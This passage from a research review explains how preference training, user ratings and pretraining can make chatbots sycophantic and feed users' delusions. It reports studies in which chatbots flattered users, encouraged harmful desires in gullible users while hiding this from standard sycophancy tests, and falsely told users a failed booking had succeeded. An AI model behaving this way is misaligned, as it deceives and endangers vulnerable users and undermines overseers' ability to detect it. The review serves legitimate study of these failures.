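Sharma and colleagues also used their set of misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher than a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably reflects detail and polish as much as agreement, because it comes from comparing a short correction with the best of 4,096 persuasive replies.

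Other reward models vary widely in how much they favour agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test of five of them on multiple-choice questions. It measured how often a model that had scored the right answer higher switched when the user suggested a wrong one. The rate ranged from 12% for one model on one set of questions to 87% for another model on a different set. On a standard collection of exam questions, two reward models of the same size, both built on Meta's Llama, switched 50% and 24% of the time. Evidently, fitting a model to preferences doesn't determine how much it will favour agreement.

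A reward model could also learn to overvalue agreement from raters who judge sensibly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that if most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will have good reason to reward validation, but the model may learn a broader link between agreement and reward. It would then score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. In this case, the second premise would hold largely independently of the first.

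#### The mixed-pair bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which patterns of choices make a reward model favour agreement. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which is the usual name for the formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. Rearranged, it is

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = log(*P* / (1 − *P*))

where *P* is the probability that raters prefer A to B. The right-hand side is the log-odds of a win for A. It is 0 when *P* is 50%, about 0.4 when *P* is 60% and about −4.6 when *P* is 1%.

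Now take a message in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that correct it. If raters compare two agreeing answers, their choice can't reveal whether they like agreement. Only a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind, can do that. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

*B* = average of log(*P* / (1 − *P*)), where *P* is the probability that the agreeing answer wins

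If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the reward model is trained on unlimited data, then *B* equals the reward gap, which is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. Agreeing answers therefore score higher on average exactly when *B* is positive.

Real choices don't follow the formula exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error:

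reward gap ≥ *B* − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the average error is two percentage points and every probability lies between 10% and 90%, the allowance is 0.02 / 0.09, or 0.22. A uniform 56% preference for agreement gives *B* = 0.24, just above the allowance, so a reward model with slightly larger errors might not learn a preference that weak.

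It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose that a model can give ten agreeing answers, all equally common, and a single correcting answer. Raters prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time. The tenth urges a frightened user to act on his belief at once, and raters choose it only 1% of the time. Then

*B* = (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 = −0.09.

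Raters favour agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but the reward model gives it a slightly lower average score than correction, because the nine preferences for agreement are weak and the one for correction is strong. Predicting what a reward model will learn therefore requires knowing how strongly raters prefer each answer, as well as how often they prefer agreement.

Balancing the data across opinions may not remove the bias, because the bias is towards agreeing with whoever is asking. If raters prefer replies that agree with the user, whether the user supports or opposes gun control, the reward model can learn to reward agreement without learning any position on guns. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own messages.

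### How training amplifies a preference

For the third premise, Shapira and colleagues treat the reward model as fixed and ask what training against it does. With the usual penalty for drift, the ideal solution for any given message is

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β*r*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. They call this a tilted policy, because it leans towards answers with a high reward. β measures how hard the training pushes. It is the reciprocal of the β in the earlier description of RLHF, where a larger value meant a tighter leash. The old probabilities belong to the model that enters preference training, which has usually been through SFT and is not a base model in the strict sense.

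Suppose that the starting model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time. Every agreeing answer has a reward of 1 and every correcting answer a reward of 0, and β = 1. After training,

share of agreement = (0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1) = 54%.

With the same reward and pressure, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing about 2.7% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72 in both cases, but a user is likely to notice the difference only in the first.

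The general result is a theorem about covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

change in the share of agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's answers. Training increases agreement if the answers that agree tend to have a large e^(β*r*), and reduces it if they tend to have a small one. In the first example, *Z* is 1.52 and the covariance is 0.36, so agreement rises 24 points, from 30% to 54%.

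When every answer either agrees or corrects, the covariance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that agree before training. It is largest when *p* is 50% and close to zero when *p* is near 0% or 100%. Shapira and colleagues infer that if a model gives the correct answer a high probability whatever the user believes, training will hardly make it more sycophantic.

Under weak pressure, the change is roughly β times the covariance between agreement and the reward itself. Its direction then depends only on whether agreement has the higher average reward, which is why the sign of *B* is informative. Strong pressure can reverse the direction because e^(β*r*) gives much more weight to the highest rewards.

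This happens in the example with ten agreeing answers. Their average reward was slightly below that of the correction, so very gentle training makes agreement rarer. At β = 1, however, training multiplies the weight of each of the nine mildly favoured answers by 1.5 and the weight of the reckless tenth by 0.01. The average multiplier is 1.35, against 1 for the correction. A model that began with 30% agreement therefore ends with 37%, because the nine answers become more common by more than enough to offset the near-disappearance of the tenth.

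A single very popular answer has a much larger effect. Suppose raters choose nine of the ten agreeing answers 40% of the time each, but choose the tenth, a thrilling one, 99% of the time. The same training raises agreement from 30% to 82%, and nearly all of that agreement comes from the tenth answer.

Tilting can't raise a probability of zero, so in this theory feedback can only amplify behaviour that already has some chance of occurring. But with strong enough training, behaviour that was too rare to notice can become common. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 5, agreement rises from 1% to 60%, and a researcher who compared the model before and after training would probably say that feedback had created the behaviour. Strong training can also give a small preference a large effect. A 56% preference for agreement, about the most that Sharma's analysis would support, raises agreement from 30%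 to only 35% at β = 1, but to 59% at β = 5.

The theory assumes an ideal training process. Real training uses limited data and stops before reaching the exact solution, and a model may find answers that score well with the reward model for reasons the raters never intended. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these complications could change the result.

### Tests of the theory

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the chatbot. In best-of-*N* selection, the chatbot writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger *N* selects more strongly for high scores. Suppose again that 30% of answers agree with the user, and that every one of them outscores every correction. The best of four will then agree unless all four are corrections, so the chance that it agrees is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

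The corresponding theorem is

change in the share of agreement = *N* × Cov(agreement, *U*^(*N* − 1))

where *U* is the proportion of the model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. This theorem is exact for any reward model, so best-of-*N* makes a convenient test.

Shapira and colleagues used prompts built on general-knowledge questions. In some, the user added a mistaken guess, and in others, the user challenged the model's first answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models.

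The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, though the largest had only about 7 billion parameters and companies often use much bigger ones.

Style may account for some of the gap. The researchers produced the two groups of answers by instructing a model either to support the user's view or to put accuracy first, so the agreeing answers may also sound warmer or more assured. The researchers didn't control for tone or length. Also, not all the prompts contain a mistake. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

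They then divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-*N* selection to answers from a different model. As *N* increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is a fair test of whether the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's, but of little else, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers.

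In the second, larger group of prompts, the same pressure made the model more truthful. If the reward gap is −1 instead of 1, training at β = 1 lowers agreement from 30% to 14%. "RLHF increases sycophancy" is therefore too general. The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the reward gaps, so sycophancy can rise even when most prompts favour correction. In the same study, the model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts after RLHF than before.

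#### Mixed results from actual training

Earlier results from Anthropic were mixed in roughly the way the theory predicts. Sharma and colleagues tracked three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is adjusting a review to suit the user's opinion of the text. Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to match the user's guess. Mimicry sycophancy is repeating the user's mistake, as when a user attributes a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath and the chatbot discusses it as Plath's.

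Feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning stage. In a separate run with a 52-billion-parameter model and a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased, while mimicry showed no clear trend. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older Claude model, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell.

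The same reward model was associated with more mimicry in one procedure and less in another. The two procedures began with different models and used different prompts, and either difference can change the sign of the covariance. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so some of it must have come from earlier stages of training.

A fall in sycophancy doesn't show that a reward model measures truthfulness well. Sharma and colleagues changed the text that Claude 2's reward model scored by adding a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. Choosing responses with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than choosing them with the original.

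In another test, researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model still chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so only about 25% of the time, because in that 25% of cases none of the answers was truthful. The reward model reduced sycophancy but passed over many truthful answers.

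Preference training can also increase agreement when nobody has rewarded it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference training on neutral data that another model, the teacher, had helped generate. Depending on the teacher, the trained model could pick up a tendency to capitulate, which the researchers measured by challenging its answers to 1,000 exam questions in 11 ways. So if agreement rises during preference training, the cause could be raters' tastes or the source of the answers they compared. The user's approval may not fully explain the agreement either, since *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models also defer to claims attributed to other sources.

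### From factual questions to delusions

Nearly all of these experiments use short exchanges about matters of fact, often with a user who admits to being unsure. For example, a rater or reward model compares a right and a wrong reply to a question about muscle and fat. Someone three weeks into a conversation about a revolutionary theory is confident, and the chatbot has already endorsed the theory hundreds of times. The theorems can cover this case, because the "message" can be an entire conversation, but the reward gap could be larger or smaller than for a trivia question, or have the opposite sign.

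Shapira's statistic also covers only agreement with a belief the user has already expressed, which is one part of delusion encouragement. But the covariance theorem holds for any feature of an answer, so a researcher could replace "agrees with the user" with "claims to be conscious". Raters might reward such claims because they are exciting, or punish them because they are absurd.

To apply the theory to delusions, we would need to know how reward models score replies that encourage them compared with sober answers, and how often the model gave such replies before preference training. The starting rate matters as much as the scores. At β = 1 and with a reward gap of 1, a model that encouraged delusions in 1% of its replies would still do so in fewer than 3% after training. If the chatbots in the chat logs were trained under similar pressure, raters alone could not have taken them from almost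 never endorsing delusions to doing so in more than a quarter of their messages.

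## Users' ratings as a training signal, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of the evidence so far concerns people paid to compare answers. Some companies also train on ratings from their chatbots' users, such as thumbs-up clicks or emoji reactions. Ratings from a user who is losing touch with reality can then affect how the chatbot answers others in the same state.

### How a click differs from a paid comparison

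Paid raters typically follow written guidelines to choose between two answers to a stranger's message, whereas users see one answer to their own message and usually don't rate it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot gave a heart emoji to about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in personal writing, requests for recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and users often gave them as a conversation ended. A developer who trains on hearts is therefore learning from a small and unrepresentative share of the chatbot's replies.

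A single click doesn't fit the formula for pairs of answers, so developers instead train a model to estimate how likely a user is to react well to an answer, given the conversation before it, and they reward the chatbot for raising that estimate. The topic or the user's mood can easily explain a click, but neither can explain why a rater prefers one of two answers to the same message, because both are the same for each answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how Meta trains conversational chatbots, reports that models trained on users' clicks gave too much weight to signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation, and that they could predict clicks just from the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play.

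Users also click before they know how the advice turned out. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his family is jealous of his discovery and that he should stop discussing it with them. He feels understood and clicks thumbs-up. If he has lost touch with them a month later, nothing in the training data connects the loss to the reply. People whose problems went away also have little reason to come back and report it. So training on clicks rewards advice that feels good immediately and never penalises it for what happens later. Paid raters don't learn the outcome either, but their guidelines can require them to consider it, and they have no personal reason to want the comforting answer to be true.

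Developers could ask users about the same advice again after days, weeks or months. They could also use a long-term measure they already have, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, but that might make matters worse. Han and colleagues found that people who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A man who returns for hours every day because the chatbot has convinced him he is saving the world counts as a success on that measure.

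### Rating answers to one's own messages

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model becomes more sycophantic when the people who write the messages also rate the answers. They suggest that a rater might prefer an answer that endorses a false belief either because it seems kinder to the user or because the rater holds the same belief. The second reason depends heavily on who does the rating.

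Suppose that one rater in five shares a certain misconception. Raters who share it choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) If developers assign raters at random, agreement wins

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%

of comparisons. The log-odds are −0.4, so the reward model learns to favour correction. If the person who stated the misconception rates the answers, agreement wins 80% of the time and the log-odds are +1.4. The reward model then learns the opposite lesson from the same pair of answers. The difference should be greatest for a private delusion, because no stranger shares it.

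Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. A direct test would have the person who wrote each message and a stranger rate the same answers, then fit a reward model to each set of ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* offers indirect evidence from its three datasets. It calculates how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

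| Comparisons included | hh-rlhf: crowd-workers playing the user | Chatbot Arena: real users | Community Alignment: annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested claims about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

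The overall figures don't support the conjecture, since real users favoured agreement slightly less than role-playing crowd-workers did. But real users favoured it much more when the stakes were high, or when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter, as we would expect if having a stake in the answer matters. On the nature of AI, the topic closest to chatbots' claims of sentience, the two groups hardly differed.

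These comparisons can't isolate the effect of rating one's own messages, because the datasets also differ in topics, answers and the instructions people received. The study didn't train a model on the ratings, so it doesn't show how much a gap of 23 points would change a chatbot's behaviour.

### The update and the rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company trained such updates. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI ran reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it.

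The April update combined fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A weighted sum shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a sober answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the sober answer leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. The primary signal's scores are the same in both cases, but with the second set of weights training makes flattery more common, as the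 covariance theorem predicts. OpenAI's post gives no weights, so these are only an illustration.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), gives the fullest account of the decisions inside the company. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had created many candidate versions of the update, and the company tried a handful of them on some of its users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups and compare the results. A version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

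OpenAI also asked its own experts to talk to new models before release, which it called a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, and one member said it was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured it. The company's standard tests of behaviour had good results, and it decided to trust the users' response.

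Users' response in the A/B test was a poor check for flattery, because the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and the developers had just trained the model to get better ratings of that kind. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

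OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The contrast between the A/B test and the public reaction fits this explanation, because praise that is pleasant in one conversation may become tiresome after several days. However, the people who complained online may have had different tastes from those who clicked thumbs-up.

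### What the episode can establish about cause

The April update comes closer than any other public case to showing that a change in feedback altered a deployed chatbot. ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering within days, and people who knew how it had been trained blamed users' ratings. But OpenAI had made several changes at once. Its "early assessment" is that each may have contributed, and it says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

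OpenAI could have tested this by training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions. Neither its posts nor the Times investigation mentions such a test, and neither gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update. The recovery doesn't show the cause either, because the new system prompt may have reduced the flattery before the rollback started, and the rollback removed all the training changes at once.

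User feedback could also have encouraged flattery outside training. OpenAI chose HH from a group of candidates partly because users liked it. This resembles best-of-*N* selection, but among whole models rather than single answers. If the candidates happened to differ in how much they flattered people, choosing the most popular would favour flattery even if the new reward signal had no effect.

HH can't explain the wider pattern of delusional conversations, which began before its release and continued after its withdrawal. In March, a month before HH was released, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. GG, the version that OpenAI restored in late April, also dated from March. OpenAI called GG more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple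 of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Allan Brooks began his conversation about pi in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

Users' ratings might still have helped shape GG. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it routinely uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models, but in its second that the April update added a reward signal based on them. It didn't explain how it had used the clicks before then, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the March version.

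If OpenAI's explanation is right, the April update amplified an existing tendency. A reward signal can restrain sycophancy only if the model already has some tendency towards it, and the April changes weakened that restraint. The explanation leaves open where the tendency came from. No one measured whether the update encouraged delusions specifically. OpenAI says that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. These behaviours are closer to what happens in the chat logs than praise for a bad business idea is, but none of them requires the user to hold a false belief.

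### Experiments that change only the feedback

Half a year before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on users' ratings could do. The researchers simulated the users, so they could decide exactly which replies earned a good rating. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already had safety training.

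Each round of the experiment had three steps.

1. The chatbot talked to a large number of simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same Llama model.
2. The simulated users rated its replies.
3. The researchers trained the chatbot to make the highest-rated replies more likely and the lowest-rated ones less likely, then started the next round with the new version.

In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful desire, such as a wish to return to drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. The original chatbot almost never encouraged such desires, but it learned to within a few rounds, and its encouragement grew more extreme as training continued. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Because users couldn't see the error, the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

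Repetition helps to explain how such rare behaviour became common. In the earlier example, one round of mild preference training raised agreement from 1% to only 2.7%, but five such rounds, each starting from the result of the last, would raise it to 60%. Williams and colleagues used a different training algorithm, so the calculation is only a rough guide to their experiment. But it shows that a company that keeps retraining its chatbot on fresh ratings could make a rare behaviour common even if each round of training was mild.

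#### Learning whom to encourage

Not every user would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the others gave good ratings to sound advice. The users' background information suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

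Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Suppose that every user gives a thumbs-up to the kind of reply they like and a thumbs-down to the other kind. A chatbot that always gives sound advice pleases 98% of users, one that always encourages harm pleases 2%, and one that can tell the groups apart pleases everyone. A chatbot that can tell them apart therefore gets better ratings by encouraging harm in gameable users, however few they are, while one that can't would get better ratings from encouraging harm only if most users were gameable.

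The targeting also appeared when the researchers left out the explicit statement that someone was gullible and gave the two groups other distinguishing traits. In real conversations, a user's own messages could provide the cue, because someone who writes about a cosmic mission is easy to tell apart from someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

Ratings from users and from paid raters differ most in how much information the chatbot has about the person rating it. It usually has none about a paid rater, so training can favour only what works on raters in general. A user's rating comes from the same person whose messages the chatbot has just processed. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters who hold the conversations themselves are an exception, because their messages also reveal something about them.

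This kind of targeting is hard to detect. The researchers ran Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests on their trained models. The scores often barely changed, and they were no different from the original model's when 2% of users were gameable. A company could therefore run a standard sycophancy test, find nothing wrong and release a chatbot that encourages its most vulnerable users.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the total. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead used deception to try to talk users out of the trip.

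The experiment shows what training can do with feedback of this kind, but not how often real users give it. The researchers wrote the rules for when gameable users reward harm, and the background information made the two groups easier to separate than they might be in practice. Williams and colleagues cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, but critics have since reported coding errors that weaken it as evidence. Williams and colleagues also argue that such ratings from a small minority of real users would be enough. That seems plausible for delusions, since people in the chat logs often welcomed the chatbot's claims, though people who welcome a claim don't necessarily give it a positive rating.

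#### Later evidence from real users

Han and colleagues ran a more controlled test of training on user feedback than the GPT-4o update provided. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way, except that they gave a model that predicted heart reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned its chatbot's users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

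The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. Hearts are so rare that the larger increase only took the rate from about 0.10% to 0.13% of messages. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user might come to see the chatbot as a friend or partner. The helpfulness scores of the two versions fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

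Because only the weight differed, this experiment shows that users' reactions changed the chatbot's manner. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with false claims, so the experiment doesn't show that users' reactions made it sycophantic in that sense. They found that the model fitted to hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. It might also give low scores to justified corrections.

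The chatbot also said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of replies without the heart signal and in 2.8% with the larger weight, because users had often given hearts to friendly farewells. Some conversations ended for no good reason, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. OpenAI's testers had made the opposite complaint about HH, that it did too much to keep people talking. The effect of user feedback evidently depends on which reaction a company counts and when users tend to give it.

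Meta later found a similar problem with thumbs-up clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and that this reproduced the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. The passage gives no measurements of sycophancy to support the comparison. The developers nevertheless concluded that models of users' clicks were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, so users' approval still has some influence over what the chatbot learns.

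## The pretraining explanation

Shapira and colleagues theorize that preference training makes some of a model's existing answers more common and others rarer. Their theory doesn't explain how a chatbot came to have answers about chosen ones and conscious machines. Writers who trace those answers to pretraining make two claims, often without distinguishing them.

One claim is that base models already tend to agree with the person they are talking to, because people in ordinary text often agree with each other. The other is that pretraining text includes mystics, cult leaders, awakening machines and collaborative fiction for the model to draw on, and that pretraining teaches the model to infer what kind of text it is continuing, so it answers a delusional message with similar text.

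These claims predict different replies. Suppose a man writes that a hidden pattern links the prime numbers to his bank statements. A model that tends to agree will confirm the pattern. A model that continues the text in the same style may write that the pattern has been waiting for him, which he never suggested. It may also produce the ridicule that such a post would attract on many forums.

### Whether base models agree with people

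The claim about agreement goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. They wrote short dialogues in which a person described their background and opinions, then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. They measured how often a model favoured the answer that matched the person's opinions.

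Perez and colleagues found that larger models agreed with users more. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with no RLHF agreed about as much as the rest. They called this worrying but perhaps to be expected, since discussion sites such as Reddit contain many conversations between people with similar views.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, found the result hard to believe. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often things happen in text, and nothing in these dialogues showed that the assistant shared the person's opinions. Suppose the second speaker in comparable text agrees 60% of the time. The pretraining penalty then averages 0.67 for a model that gives agreement a 60% probability and 1.23 for one that gives it 95%. So a base model should agree almost every time only if nearly everyone does in text similar to the prompt.

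Nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on several OpenAI models, with 200 to 400 questions per model. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the answer that agreed with the user, where 0.50 is chance.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | 0.49 |
| code-davinci-002 | None | 0.57 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 |
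| text-davinci-001 | Imitation of highly rated answers | 0.60 |
| text-davinci-002 | Imitation of highly rated answers | 0.95 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | 0.93 |

In 2023 nostalgebraist repeated the analysis more carefully and added OpenAI's newest base models. The larger one, davinci-002, agreed about 53% of the time.

#### Attempts to reconcile the results

Perez's team at Anthropic counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was the more probable one, whereas nostalgebraist averaged that answer's probability. The results hardly changed when nostalgebraist switched to counting, although the two methods can give very different scores. A model that gave the agreeing answer a 55% probability on every question would score 55% by averaging and 100% by counting. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, but matching Anthropic's wording raised davinci's agreement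 only from 54% to 57% and lowered davinci-002's by one percentage point.

Another suggestion was that Anthropic's "zero steps" model was not a true base model. In earlier work, the company had started RLHF from a model already trained to behave as though its prompt contained 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Such a model has learned to play an assistant, so its agreement might come from the samples rather than from the internet. Nostalgebraist had already asked Perez about this, and Perez replied that the paper used no such preparation. If Perez was right, Anthropic's base models did agree more than OpenAI's, and nobody in the exchange could explain why. Differences in pretraining data are an obvious possible cause, but neither company had published its data.

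OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning, yet it was at least as agreeable as text-davinci-003, which was trained with it. This makes it harder to blame reinforcement learning for the agreeableness. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including model-written ones that people had rated highly, so human ratings may have mattered by helping select the examples it copied. Even that is uncertain, because OpenAI listed the same kind of training for text-davinci-001, which agreed only 60% of the time. The content of the examples probably mattered more than the type of training.

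A base model may not have a single rate of agreement, because it continues whatever document the prompt resembles, and people agree with each other on some websites and quarrel on others. Perez's dialogues also asked for opinions, often on questions without a correct answer, so a high score would not show that a base model endorses claims it would otherwise treat as false. Researchers have since been able to track agreement across training checkpoints in open models, which avoids comparing two companies' undisclosed training methods.

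*When AI Colludes*, a May 2026 viewpoint article by Tahseen, draws on psychiatry to argue against the pretraining explanation. It borrows the clinical term "collusion", which means accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it. An AI system can collude in this sense only if something in its training or use rewards agreement with people whose reliability nobody has assessed. Tahseen thinks this applies least to pretraining, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction and its text includes textbooks and research papers that contradict common errors.

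This is a reasonable objection to the claim about agreement, though Tahseen has no measurements of base models. She cites OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update as evidence that later training can introduce sycophancy that the base model lacked. But OpenAI compared the update with the previous version of GPT-4o, which had already been through all the later stages of training. Her objection also doesn't address the other claim, because a model can learn how a cult leader talks without anyone rewarding it for agreeing with one.

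### Inferring what kind of text comes next

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why a model trained only on prediction would learn about characters. It defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A model that can infer these from the first few sentences will predict the rest better, so pretraining favours this ability.

The same reasoning applies to kinds of text. A simple way to write it is

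probability of a reply = sum over kinds of text of (probability of that kind, given the prompt) × (probability of the reply in that kind of text)

Suppose that one dialogue in a thousand in the training data comes from a story about a machine waking up, and that each of a user's messages is five times as likely to occur in such a story as in an ordinary conversation. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the messages as independent.) The probability that the model is continuing such a story rises from 0.1% to 11% after three messages and to 76% after five. The machine in the story will probably say it is conscious, whether or not the user has raised the subject.

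Pretraining could explain behaviour that a tendency to agree with users can't, such as the chatbot dismissing a user's evidence against AI sentience. A machine in a story about awakening would probably insist that it was awake.

In several of the conversations Moore's team studied, the user gave the chatbot plenty of evidence about the kind of text they were writing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes one participant who asked the chatbot to role-play a prophet and help write mystical texts, and who eventually identified the chatbot with one of the beings in those texts. Another gave it a large amount of writing about AI consciousness and superintelligence. A good predictor of text would continue in the same style. But these chatbots had been trained further after pretraining, so the explanation also needs an account of how much of the base model's behaviour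 survives that training.

### How later training selects a character

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), give the most developed answer in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of these, called the Assistant. They don't claim the idea as their own and credit several earlier writers, including nostalgebraist.

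On this view, training on an answer also shifts the Assistant towards the kind of character who would give that answer. Marks and colleagues use this view to explain a strange result from 2025, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began expressing a desire to harm people. A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made malice in general more likely. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, because writing it on request is no sign of malice.

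If the same thing happens with flattery, raters could cause behaviour they never rewarded. Suppose they repeatedly favour replies that call a user's ordinary idea profound. A character who talks that way might be an insincere salesman, an overexcited friend, or a guru who thinks the user has a destiny. Training would then make all three more likely, including the guru, whose other habits the model would have learned in pretraining and no rater would have seen. This account combines the pretraining and rater-feedback explanations. Nobody has shown that this happened in a commercial chatbot.

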